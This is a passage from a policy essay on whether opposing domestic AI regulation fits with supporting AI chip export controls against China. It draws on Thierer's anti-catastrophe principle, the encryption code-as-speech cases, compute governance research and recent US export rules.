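Thierer sets out the exception in the 2016 edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, in a section on when precaution makes sense. He writes that restricting a technology in advance might be justified when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Precaution generally makes no sense, he says, for harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. He calls this narrower idea of precaution an "anti-catastrophe principle". He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments restrict for good reason.

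Even when a technology meets these criteria, officials should still compare the benefits and costs of a restriction, and ask whether it would work and what new dangers it might create. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned against averting one catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". The burden of proof stays with the government throughout. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, an article about Thierer's ideas, gives the example of drones. Regulators might be able to justify limits on flying drones just above airport runways, but not a ban on most commercial drones.

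Chip sales to China are more likely to justify precaution if a harm needs only one of the five features rather than all of them. The book seems to require all five, since Thierer reserves precaution for "the most unambiguously worst-case scenarios that meet those criteria". *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) joins a similar list with "or" and adds harms that directly threaten "life and limb". Chip sales would fail the stricter test, because nobody can show that a given shipment will probably cause immediate harm. They could meet the looser one, since a hostile state might do something catastrophic with advanced AI, but an American model that might help someone make a biological weapon could meet it too. Neither test clearly allows chip controls while excluding rules for American developers.

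Thierer thought in 2022 that autonomous weapons already met his test, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling might. He also accepted limits on civilian uses of nuclear and chemical technology because misuse could be so dangerous. AI chips, like these technologies, have both civilian and military uses. But he said the vast majority of AI products were different, and that lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law would usually deal with their harms better than prior restraint.

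None of those remedies works against a foreign army. An American whose electricity fails after a Chinese cyberattack cannot usefully sue the attackers, and no regulator can recall their chips. This is a good reason to treat exports differently from products sold at home, where courts can often identify whoever caused the harm and make them pay.

### Thierer on compute and hostile states

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study published in June 2023, applies the exception to AI most directly. It considers proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe by controlling compute. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, had published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

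He thought such controls would fail. He said that code is hard to contain and that researchers can do AI work at home on ordinary hardware. Governments were also trying to get more computing power. Britain had recently set aside £900 million for AI computing, including a new supercomputer, and China was investing heavily. He concluded that governments would ignore any call to limit their total compute.

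This argument against asking every country to limit itself has less force against one country limiting another. The United States would need China's agreement for a global cap, but it can refuse a sale without that agreement. Thierer was open to a similar approach in some cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested five ways to control very dangerous technologies, including worldwide surveillance and restrictions on access to key materials. Thierer rejected the surveillance as unworkable and dangerous, but he thought restrictions on materials might have more merit for autonomous weapons.

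Later in the study, he considered what countries might do alone or in pairs. His example was Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and was probably the work of the United States and Israel. He worried that governments would use the same method against a rival's AI and provoke a wider conflict. He described export controls as one of the "less risky actions" available. He wrote that they would continue to help keep certain countries, including China, from technologies that "might give rise to existential risks".

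Thierer stated the exception openly and explicitly applied it to exports. He argued that controls should be narrow and should target states with clearly hostile intentions. He thought such intentions were easier to identify in Iran or North Korea than in China, where American companies do much more business. He also warned that other sellers would emerge and that broad restrictions might hurt American companies more than the targeted countries. His later criticism of chip controls is consistent with this position, since he accepts export controls in principle but doubts that broad ones against China will work.

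This makes him a poor example of the combination that critics find suspicious. Vice President Vance and the AI Action Plan did support controls. Both referred to adversaries and national security, and both stated their exception openly. But neither said how probable or serious a danger must be before the government may restrict a technology in advance, so it is hard to tell which domestic dangers would qualify.

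### A chip licence and a model licence

In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that included both licensing for AI developers and export controls on AI hardware and models. Developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To get and keep a licence, they would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

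| Feature | Licence to sell an AI chip to China | Licence for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the sale | Before release, and possibly before training |
| Burden of proof | On the seller; for the most powerful chips, officials start from refusal | On the developer, who must show adequate testing and risk management |
| Official discretion | Wide, but the chip's power is easy to measure | Wide, over risks that are hard to measure |
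| Court review | Very limited | Normal, unless Congress limits it |
| Correcting a mistake | Officials can later allow a sale they refused, but cannot recall a chip | A developer can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight one |

Someone who distrusts officials should find a chip licence worse than a model licence in one respect, because decisions about it are harder to challenge in court. Companies can usually ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that kind of review. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but those claims are much harder to win. Decisions about a model licence would be subject to ordinary court review unless Congress exempted them.

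The best argument for treating the two differently might seem to be that BIS can revoke an export licence but cannot get the chip back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect its diversion through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls provide none of these abilities. A mistaken approval could therefore benefit a hostile buyer for years. Officials can reverse a mistaken refusal, although by then the customer may have switched to Huawei.

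But the permanence of mistakes is an even better argument for reviewing open-weight models than for licensing chip exports. A chip can do only so much computing before it becomes obsolete, whereas people can copy a published model without limit. People who defend chip licences because mistakes are permanent therefore have a reason to support reviewing the most capable open-weight models before release, although most opponents of AI regulation reject such reviews. The argument is much weaker for closed models, because the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a government order.

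### What danger the controls are meant to prevent

Supporters of chip controls have different dangers in mind. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by a supporter, distinguishes researchers worried about existential risk from China hawks and protectionists. Protectionism aside, the case for the controls can be read in at least three ways.

One argument for chip controls is that they keep advanced chips from China's army. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, describes AI as a tool that can improve weapons systems, and reads the Export Control Reform Act as covering commercial AI because it has both civilian and military uses. On this reading, controlling chips is an indirect way to control the software that the army would run on them. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes American policy as an attempt to limit military use of AI software without restricting exports of the software itself,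 and calls chip controls "leaky proxies".

Another reading is that the controls keep the United States ahead of China in AI generally, including in business. A third is that they keep a hostile state from gaining catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to disable power grids or design a pandemic virus. Someone can believe all three, but each supports a different policy.

| | Keep chips from China's army | Stay ahead of China | Keep catastrophic capabilities from a hostile state |
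|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian buyers in China | Sell if the army can't use the chips | Refuse, since commercial AI counts too | Allow small sales or monitored cloud access, but not enough to build dangerous models |
| Sales to allies | Sell, with checks on resale | Sell once American buyers have enough | Sell if the ally can keep chips and models secure |
| Open-weight models | Restrict those with clear military uses | Delay the best ones, unless their spread helps America more | Restrict those with catastrophic capabilities |
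| Security duties on US labs | For models with military uses | For the leading models | For dangerous models, plus tests to identify them |
| Evidence that would end the controls | Proof that civilian buyers can keep chips from the army | Signs that the controls are shrinking the lead | Proof that the capabilities are harmless, that defences work, or that China has them anyway |

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales fits a mix of the first two columns. Its conditions on military and remote users make sense if the worry is China's army, and its cap on quantity makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead. If the main worry were a catastrophic capability, we would expect the rule to limit how capable a model the Chinese buyer may train, but none of its main conditions does so.

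The Biden administration's diffusion rule fits the catastrophic-risk reading better, because it covered many friendly countries and the weights of closed models. But it did not restrict open-weight models, which are the easiest for a hostile state to get. The AI Action Plan didn't restrict them either, though it supported chip controls. Leaving them unrestricted is hard to reconcile with a fear of catastrophic capabilities, but it makes sense for someone who thinks America gains influence when the world uses its models.

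*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Belfield describing the 2022 and 2023 rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips. But the nuclear non-proliferation treaty applies to America's allies too, and inspectors visit their civilian plants. If chip controls were mainly about preventing catastrophe, they would probably look more like the treaty.

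Chip controls designed to prevent catastrophe might look different from current US policy. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* supports chip controls because they reduce existential risk, but it sees no clear safety reason to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, which seemed well below the level of danger at the time. It suggests banning chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous work. The US government has gone in the other direction, licensing some chip sales to China while restricting cloud access.

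Thierer's test also gives very different results for the three readings. A Chinese attack with AI-guided weapons would be tangible and possibly catastrophic, but it isn't imminent and depends on a war. An engineered pandemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable. Losing a lead isn't a tangible harm and matters only because of what China might do next, so the argument based on it, which is the most common one for chip controls, is the furthest from the exception for catastrophic risk.

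People who support chip controls to preserve a national advantage are applying a looser standard for restricting trade, not an unstated exception for catastrophic risk. Opponents of regulation may find this standard harder to limit, because it can also justify intervention at home, as in the GAIN AI Act.

### If powerful AI is near

Several writers argue that strict chip controls make sense mainly if AI will soon transform the economy or warfare. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, compares two forecasts without choosing between them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. If he is right, having fewer chips for a few years would limit how much AI China could run at the decisive time, even if it copied the best models. If the important advances take ten years or more, China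 may have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue and encouraged Chinese ones.

The conclusion can reverse depending on the date, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China has 40 units of compute under open sales, growing by 30% a year. Under controls it has 10, but its chip industry responds to the shortage and its compute grows by 60% a year.

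| China's compute | Now | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sales | 40 | 88 | 551 |
| Controls | 10 | 41 | 1,100 |

If the decisive advance comes in three years, China will have less than half the compute it would have had without the controls, but if it comes in ten, China will have twice as much. China's compute with the controls overtakes its compute without them after a little less than seven years.

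The conclusion depends on whether controls make China's compute grow much faster, which the evidence doesn't settle. If its compute would grow by 30% either way, the controls would keep it at a quarter of what it would be with open sales indefinitely. Controls on chipmaking equipment could hold the growth rate down, which helps explain why some observers, according to ICLE, want to tighten them while relaxing controls on chips.

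In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* used similar reasoning to defend the sale of H200s. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, or level off for a long time. They wanted the strictest enforceable controls if superintelligence was achievable. Brookings replied that progress seemed to have "hit a wall", so the strictest controls were no longer justified.

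AI kept improving in 2026. In June, Feith told the Senate that Anthropic's Mythos model was a warning of how powerful AI could become at cyberattacks, and the next day the government restricted foreign access to the model. Anyone who accepts the Brookings article's reasoning should now favour strict controls more than the article did, although this doesn't prove that such controls are right, because superintelligence hasn't arrived. Forecasts of AI progress matter less to someone worried about China's army, which could use today's AI to choose targets.

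The belief that powerful AI is near also strengthens the case for domestic regulation. If AI will be able to cause a catastrophe in three years, American developers could cause one by accident, or criminals could cause one using American models. Amodei supports chip controls and, in June 2026, endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably oppose both chip controls and domestic regulation.

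An opponent of AI regulation who expects rapid progress and wants only chip controls needs a further reason to reject domestic rules. They might think that China is much more likely to misuse AI than America is to have an accident with it. They might also think that domestic rules would make America lose its lead, although even strict ones would probably reduce the lead much less than large chip sales to China would.

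Sunstein's warning about creating new catastrophes also applies to chip controls. ICLE describes two ways they could make a war over Taiwan more likely. When Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan's factories, China has less to lose from a war that destroys those factories. The controls also encourage China to build its own advanced factories, which would further reduce its dependence on Taiwan. This is speculative, because China's decision would depend on much more than chips, and its companies still use many ordinary chips from Taiwan. But such a war would itself be a catastrophe, so anyone who defends chip controls as a way to prevent catastrophe has to consider this risk.

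### The charge of inconsistency, and the opposite policy

Some critics think the combination is inconsistent whatever danger its supporters have in mind. In a Guardian opinion piece, *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) call the story of American deregulation a "critical misconception". They say the government mostly leaves chatbots and image generators alone but intervenes heavily in the chips they depend on, an approach they describe as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise calls chip controls the "toothier part" of American regulation of frontier AI.

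Alanoca and Lévesque compare this with early European rules, which focused on uses of AI in areas such as health, employment and policing. They think it is hard to justify ignoring harms to society while readily intervening for national security, and they want governments to be more open about how and why they regulate.

They are right that the United States does not leave the AI industry alone, which is a fair criticism of politicians who say it does. The criticism is weaker against someone who specifically opposes rules for developers. A government can restrict exports of missile guidance systems without regulating satellite navigation in cars. But supporters of chip controls cannot consistently argue that officials understand technology too poorly to restrict it in advance, only that chips are easier to judge than models.

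In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue for almost the reverse of opposing AI regulation while supporting chip controls. They would keep American models open to the world, regulate AI at home, cooperate with other countries on shared risks and strengthen the social safety net before AI displaces workers. They call chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They think Washington is wrong to believe that denying technology to rivals will preserve America's lead and that regulation at home would hand the lead to China.

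Their main evidence on regulation is that China already regulates AI. It introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media such as deepfakes in 2022, and on generative AI in 2023. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed registration by the end of 2025, and the industry kept advancing quickly.

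China's record is good evidence that review before release doesn't have to stop an AI industry. It doesn't show how much the review burdens the industry, or that it makes AI much safer, since part of its purpose is to control political content. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that China would not have discouraged purchases of the H200 if it were putting the race for the most capable AI above everything else. Feith suggests instead that some Chinese officials may have been holding out for better Blackwell chips, or that Chinese companies may already have had better chips through smuggling, remote access and purchases abroad.

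Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. They would address this by testing American models at home, which would help protect against misuse by both Americans and foreigners. Testing would do little about a hostile state that trains its own model, because that model would never be tested in America. Chip controls could slow such a state, but they would not stop an American criminal from using an American model. Anyone who fears both dangers has a reason to want both policies, as Amodei and Senator Hawley do.

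### A hostile buyer or a dangerous technology

People who oppose AI regulation but support chip controls can reply that their exception is about a hostile actor, not about AI. The controls let a cloud company in Ohio buy the same chip that they bar a company in Shanghai from buying. If the problem is the buyer, requiring American developers to get a licence would not address it.

Feith's comparison with selling rockets to the Soviet Union relies on this reply, but the comparison supports him less than it seems to. American companies also need a government licence to launch rockets at home, since a rocket can kill people whoever owns it. Right after mentioning rockets, Feith said that AI would probably soon have moments in biology like the one Mythos represented for cyberattacks. A model that could help the Chinese government make a biological weapon might also help a terrorist in the United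 States make one.

Stolen model weights are a harder case for people who support chip controls but oppose domestic regulation, because the threat is foreign but the weights are in an American lab. Export licensing doesn't stop theft, so if China's government wants the weights of the best American model, the developer's own security may be the only obstacle. Developers have good reasons to protect their weights, but a company risks only its own business, while a hostile state with the model could harm the whole country. Lawsuits won't correct this, because victims of a foreign attack could rarely prove that it depended on a particular stolen model. Supporters of chip controls therefore have a reason to support a minimum security requirement for American labs.

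The AI Action Plan asked agencies to work with developers on security, without making it mandatory. The government has the power to go further. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawal of the diffusion rule left the underlying legal authority in place. A control on model weights affects even developers that never ship anything abroad, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A developer may therefore need to restrict its own staff's access.

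A duty to protect weights is still much narrower than a licence for models. A company must follow rules on how to guard a model but remains free to decide what to build and which Americans to serve. Someone who believes in permissionless innovation could accept this duty and oppose licensing, as long as they admit that the duty regulates AI developers.

Distillation raises the same problem even when no one steals a model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect through an ordinary paid account. American developers also do this with their own models, but Feith calls its large-scale use by Chinese labs "the mass IP theft of the AI age". A rule against Chinese customers would be easy to evade, because a Chinese lab could open accounts through companies in other countries. To enforce the rule, American developers would have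 to verify customers' identities in every country and watch for suspicious patterns of questions.

The bill that Feith supports would require much less of AI labs. Under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the government would identify foreign actors who extract information from closed models and share what it learns with the models' owners. Supporters in Congress have been more willing to impose requirements on American chipmakers, through bills such as the Chip Security Act, than on American AI labs. If sharing information doesn't stop distillation, they will face pressure to require labs to check their customers, much as they extended chip controls to companies that rent out computing power.

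The reply about hostile actors is weakest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot publish a model to everyone except China. Thierer asked Congress in 2025 to let open-source AI "blossom globally", which is consistent with his doubts about containing China. Supporters of strict chip controls can also accept open weights if their concern is how much AI China can use. A Chinese company that downloads an American model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers, and an army needs them to run it across thousands of drones and sensors.

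That answer fails for catastrophic capabilities, because a single copy of a model, which takes few chips to run, might be enough to help design a pandemic virus. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models in December 2026. If that gap holds, anyone in China or elsewhere could download a model with a dangerous ability about six months after that ability first appears in a closed American model.

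## Can chips be restricted if AI is ordinary software or protected speech?

Some opponents of AI regulation say that AI is ordinary software, and some say that code is speech. People often conflate the two claims, but they have different implications for chip controls. Someone who thinks code is speech can support export controls on chips and chipmaking tools without contradiction. Someone who calls AI ordinary software can also support them if they mean only that AI has many uses. If they mean that AI isn't especially dangerous, they have little reason to keep AI chips from China.

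Andreessen Horowitz treated AI as ordinary software in 2025, comparing it to a computer under the heading "Regulate harms, not AI model development". Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that using AI is no defence to breaking the law, so existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover much misuse. They wanted legislators to fill any gaps in those laws rather than burden developers because of "speculative fear".

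The speech claim is that code, and perhaps a model's output, is expression, so the government should not require permission to publish it. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and American courts distrust it more than almost any other limit on speech. The claim doesn't depend on AI being fairly safe, because the First Amendment also protects people who publish dangerous ideas.

### When computers needed export licences

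The comparison with computers overlooks that American law restricted which countries could buy powerful ones, even though it did not dictate how to build them. In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in "Mtops", or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers, as Reason's *Control Freaks* (1999) describes. Close allies could buy freely. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third tier, where sales of machines above 2,000 Mtops could face delays and those above 7,000 were barred. Iran and North Korea, in the fourth tier, could buy nothing.

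Officials set those limits in 1996, when computers that powerful seemed rather futuristic. Three years later ordinary business computers were exceeding them, and selling a Beijing customer a PC with two Pentium III chips had become a hassle. The government kept changing the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, the Clinton administration loosened them in 1995 and 1996. Congress partly reversed this in 1998, after reports that American machines had reached Russian and Chinese military laboratories, and President Clinton loosened them again in July 1999.

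Officials said high-performance computers had become too widely available to control. In *Export Controls*, GAO, Congress's investigative agency, criticized the officials for never explaining how a hostile country might use a computer of any given power. Buyers could also link weaker machines together. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) counted clusters of easily available workstations as high-performance computers.

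Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked the fixed limits but said that even strong supporters of free trade could see the logic of keeping high-tech devices from rogue states and terrorists. It added, "If security crimps sales, so be it." It proposed instead banning exports of only the world's top-ranked computers, perhaps the first 1,000 or as many as 3,000, so that the limit would rise automatically as computers improved. It also predicted that China would eventually get the computers it wanted. In 2010 a Chinese supercomputer using American processors became the fastest in the world.

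The Cato Institute's *Trade*, a chapter in its 2001 handbook for Congress, called export barriers "inherently suspect". It proposed a more general test, under which American companies would be free to sell whatever foreign competitors already sell freely unless the sale presented a "clear danger to U.S. citizens or world peace".

Today's best AI chips don't clearly pass the first part of that test, because Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines fail it, since only ASML makes them. But Tokyo Electron sells China tools that do the same work as restricted American ones, so the test favours letting American toolmakers sell theirs unless Japan adopts matching controls or the sale is clearly dangerous. Someone who believed all this in 2001 could support a ban on selling the most powerful AI chips to China and still oppose any rule on how American companies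 build models.

### How encryption code became speech

The speech claim comes from a dispute over encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The US government restricted its export because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, it said he did because Snuffle was a munition. It later dropped the requirement for the paper but not for the code. Bernstein sued. During the case, the Commerce Department took over export controls on civilian encryption, and its rules treated putting code on the internet as an export unless the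 publisher took steps to keep foreigners from getting it.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which is lawful only if officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court can review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to stop publication.

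The encryption rules failed on at least the first two counts. They gave officials 90 days to decide on an application, but the limit no longer applied once the application went to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Chip licences today have a similar timetable and very limited court review, so the licensing rules would probably fail the same test if selling a chip counted as speech.

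The Ninth Circuit stressed that its ruling was narrow, saying, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The dissenting judge thought code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He noted that the rules also covered encryption hardware, and concluded that they targeted what the product did, not anyone's ideas.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. A district judge ruled against him, calling encryption software "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware that does encryption".

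On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do things. A court then considers what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it. National security can outweigh the right to publish, but the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard.

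Neither professor won a final ruling against the rules. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, a step that Camp's *Code as Speech* partly explains. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court. By then the government had changed the rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Encryption and Wiretapping* (2001), from January 2000 companies could sell encryption products to private buyers in all but seven countries after a single technical review. Anyone could export publicly available source code without a review.

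Code can count as speech and still be regulated. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. It is also unclear how far the speech argument extends to AI. The Ninth Circuit relied on people's ability to read source code. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large model in the same way, although researchers do publish and study them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

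### Whether free-market groups have changed their minds

Free-market groups opposed the encryption rules much more strongly than the limits on supercomputers. In 1998, when the government still restricted most exports of encryption stronger than 56 bits, Singleton argued in the Cato paper *Encryption Policy for the 21st Century* that people needed strong encryption to protect themselves from spies and thieves. Even after the government loosened the rules in 2000, Cato wanted the remaining ones lifted "without qualification". It said that making companies submit encryption products for review before release was a prior restraint and violated the First Amendment.

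The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The SAFE Bill Keying in on Encryption Reform* (1999) added that export controls on encryption hurt Americans at home. A company could save money by making one weak version of its product for everybody, instead of a strong one for Americans and a weak one for foreigners. Other companies left the country. The paper named Hush Communications, which offered free encrypted email, as one of the firms that had set up in places without encryption rules.

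In the 1990s, these groups wanted to abolish controls on encryption, partly on principle, while at least some of them accepted controls on the most powerful computers. This is evidence against the suspicion that the distinction between code and hardware was invented recently to excuse chip controls.

It does little to help today's supporters of chip controls, though, because the same organizations now mostly criticize those controls. In 2025 Reason objected to the Biden administration's diffusion rule because it restricted both chips and model weights, and quoted Cato's Matthew Mittelsteadt criticizing both restrictions. Reason may have become more opposed to hardware controls since 1999, when it was willing to ban exports of the top machines, but two articles by different writers are weak evidence of a change. The politicians and companies that oppose AI regulation but support chip controls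 are a different group, and few of them took part in the encryption dispute.

### Published software and secret weights

Export rules already make a large exception for speech. They don't cover published software, so an American developer can put an open-weight model online for the whole world, including China, without an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exclusion as putting First Amendment values into the regulations. Congress wrote a comparable exception for "informational materials" into a separate law on economic sanctions.

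BIS can more easily remove the exclusion for published software, because it is in regulations that BIS can rewrite. In the 1990s the government had a similar exclusion for most software but did not apply it to encryption, which is why Bernstein needed a licence. If BIS also denied the exclusion to open-weight models, their developers would have a much better speech claim than any chip company has.

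According to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights freely available to the public. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, so publication could raise the threshold for controlling closed models.

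Under this arrangement, a developer might need a licence to send its secret weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone, including people in China. If the rule was meant to keep capable models from adversaries, it restricted the less dangerous act. It makes more sense as an attempt to avoid a legal fight over prior restraint, or as a judgment that open models did more good than harm.

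The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also used control of chips to regulate software made abroad. It covered model weights that a foreign company produced in a data centre full of controlled American chips, even if someone else later modified the model. This suggests that the government did not see chips and software as entirely separate.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave them 120 days from publication, until 15 May, and the Trump administration announced two days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the rule rescinded, but Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement did not formally repeal it. The bureau repealed it only in November 2026, so for about a year and a half the control list had an entry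 for model weights that nobody enforced.

### Why a chip is easier to control than a model

A supporter of chip controls can argue on practical grounds without settling the constitutional question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It compares compute with AI's other inputs and with finished models on four properties. Governments can detect large amounts of compute, because it requires thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. They can exclude people from it, because a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have. They can also count chips and measure their performance. Finally, very few companies make the chips.

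| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy to keep from people | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Made by few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but the difference between the first and last columns is real. A company that sells a chip to a buyer in Shanghai has one fewer chip, whereas a company that sends a model there still has the model, and the buyer can copy it for others. This gives someone who thinks most technology regulation is futile a reason to treat chips as an exception.

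CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had reached a similar conclusion before the broad chip controls existed. It advised against new export controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and non-military data, because they were unlikely to work and could hurt American companies. It thought controlling chipmaking tools would be highly effective, but was much less keen on controlling the chips themselves. It warned that restricting chips without first restricting the tools would probably push other countries into making their own chips. The practical argument is therefore stronger for tool controls than for chip controls.

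The same argument could also be used to justify regulating AI developers, which opponents of AI regulation won't like. The last row of the table gives trained models the same rating as chips because only a few companies can train a leading one. Those companies are easy to find, and most are American. If having few suppliers makes regulation simple and spares everyone else, that applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Nvidia.

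Sastry and colleagues discuss making cloud companies report large training runs, an international register of AI chips, and hardware that would let several parties block a risky training run, though they disagree among themselves about which of these would be wise. They also think that the most severe risks call for regulating how companies develop models, because regulators could not find every copy of a model later. The physical properties of chips make it possible for a government to restrict compute effectively, but they are not a reason to restrict only foreigners' compute.

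Physical control also weakens once people rent computing power, because officials then have to find out who a data centre's customers are and what they are doing. The chips themselves are not easy to track either, since smugglers seem to have taken hundreds of thousands of them into China.

### Ink, newsprint and printing plants

A critic can object that selling someone a chip is similar to letting them publish a model. The government restricts Nvidia's chips because of the models that Chinese companies would train and run on them, so a chip control is a way to stop software from being created. If the software is speech, the control indirectly limits speech.

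American courts sometimes treat a burden on the materials used to produce speech as a burden on speech. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so a few large papers paid nearly all of the tax. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983 because the state had singled out the press, and a small group of newspapers in particular, when it could have used an ordinary sales tax.

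Chips are to AI developers roughly what ink and paper are to newspapers, so the case would matter a great deal if the government rationed compute domestically. If Congress barred American companies from training a model on more than 50,000 chips, developers could argue that the law limited how much they could express and singled out a handful of them.

The comparison is much less useful against an export control, mainly because the buyer is foreign. In 2020 the Supreme Court said it was long settled that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so a company in Shanghai would have no constitutional claim. Export rules also restrict the American seller, though, and in Bernstein's case the Ninth Circuit said it was concerned with his right to speak, not foreigners' right to hear him. But Bernstein wanted to communicate something, whereas Nvidia wants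 to sell a product that carries no message.

The Ninth Circuit also discussed building permits, which are a closer comparison to chip controls. An official could use a printing plant's building permit to punish a newspaper, but courts don't treat building permits in general as censorship because they are too blunt a tool for it. A limit on processing power is similarly blunt, since it applies whether the buyer wants to train a chatbot or forecast the weather, and nobody at BIS reads what the chips produce before deciding on a license.

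Chip controls still come close to regulating speech in two places. One is the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which makes a limit on sharing software a condition of selling hardware by restricting how a Chinese cloud company shares the weights of models trained on the chips. The Chinese company has no First Amendment claim, but Americans might. In 1965 the Supreme Court recognized a right to receive publications from abroad, even communist propaganda, and many American start-ups build on free Chinese models. A court would probably find such a claim too remote to block a chip control, since nobody has a right to a model that a foreign company never made.

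Companies that depend on export licences may also censor themselves. In the 1990s, software vendors told the National Research Council that they had good reason to keep quiet about the encryption rules, because the officials in charge of those rules also decided on their exports. Chip companies have the same reason today. Nvidia has still spoken out, but smaller companies are more likely to feel the pressure.

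Courts can uphold a law on national security grounds even when it affects speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that would shut TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, but accepted the government's concern about China collecting data on Americans.

### A right to compute

Some opponents of AI regulation include hardware in the freedom they defend. In April 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, under which the state may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act covers both hardware and software, and it links the right to compute with property rights and free expression. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills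 for conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar law for other states.

A supporter of such laws can't easily argue that only restrictions on code, not chips, affect liberty. But in practice the laws don't conflict with chip controls. Montana's act binds the state's own government, and no state can override federal export rules. The act also concerns what people in Montana may do with computers, and someone can support that right without believing that a company in Shanghai has it too.

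The act's demanding "narrowly tailored" standard is harder to reconcile with export controls, because a licence requirement for every buyer in China, from weapons laboratories to video game companies, is not narrow. Someone who wants this standard for domestic rules but accepts almost any export rule is relying entirely on the buyer being foreign.

### Checks on American customers

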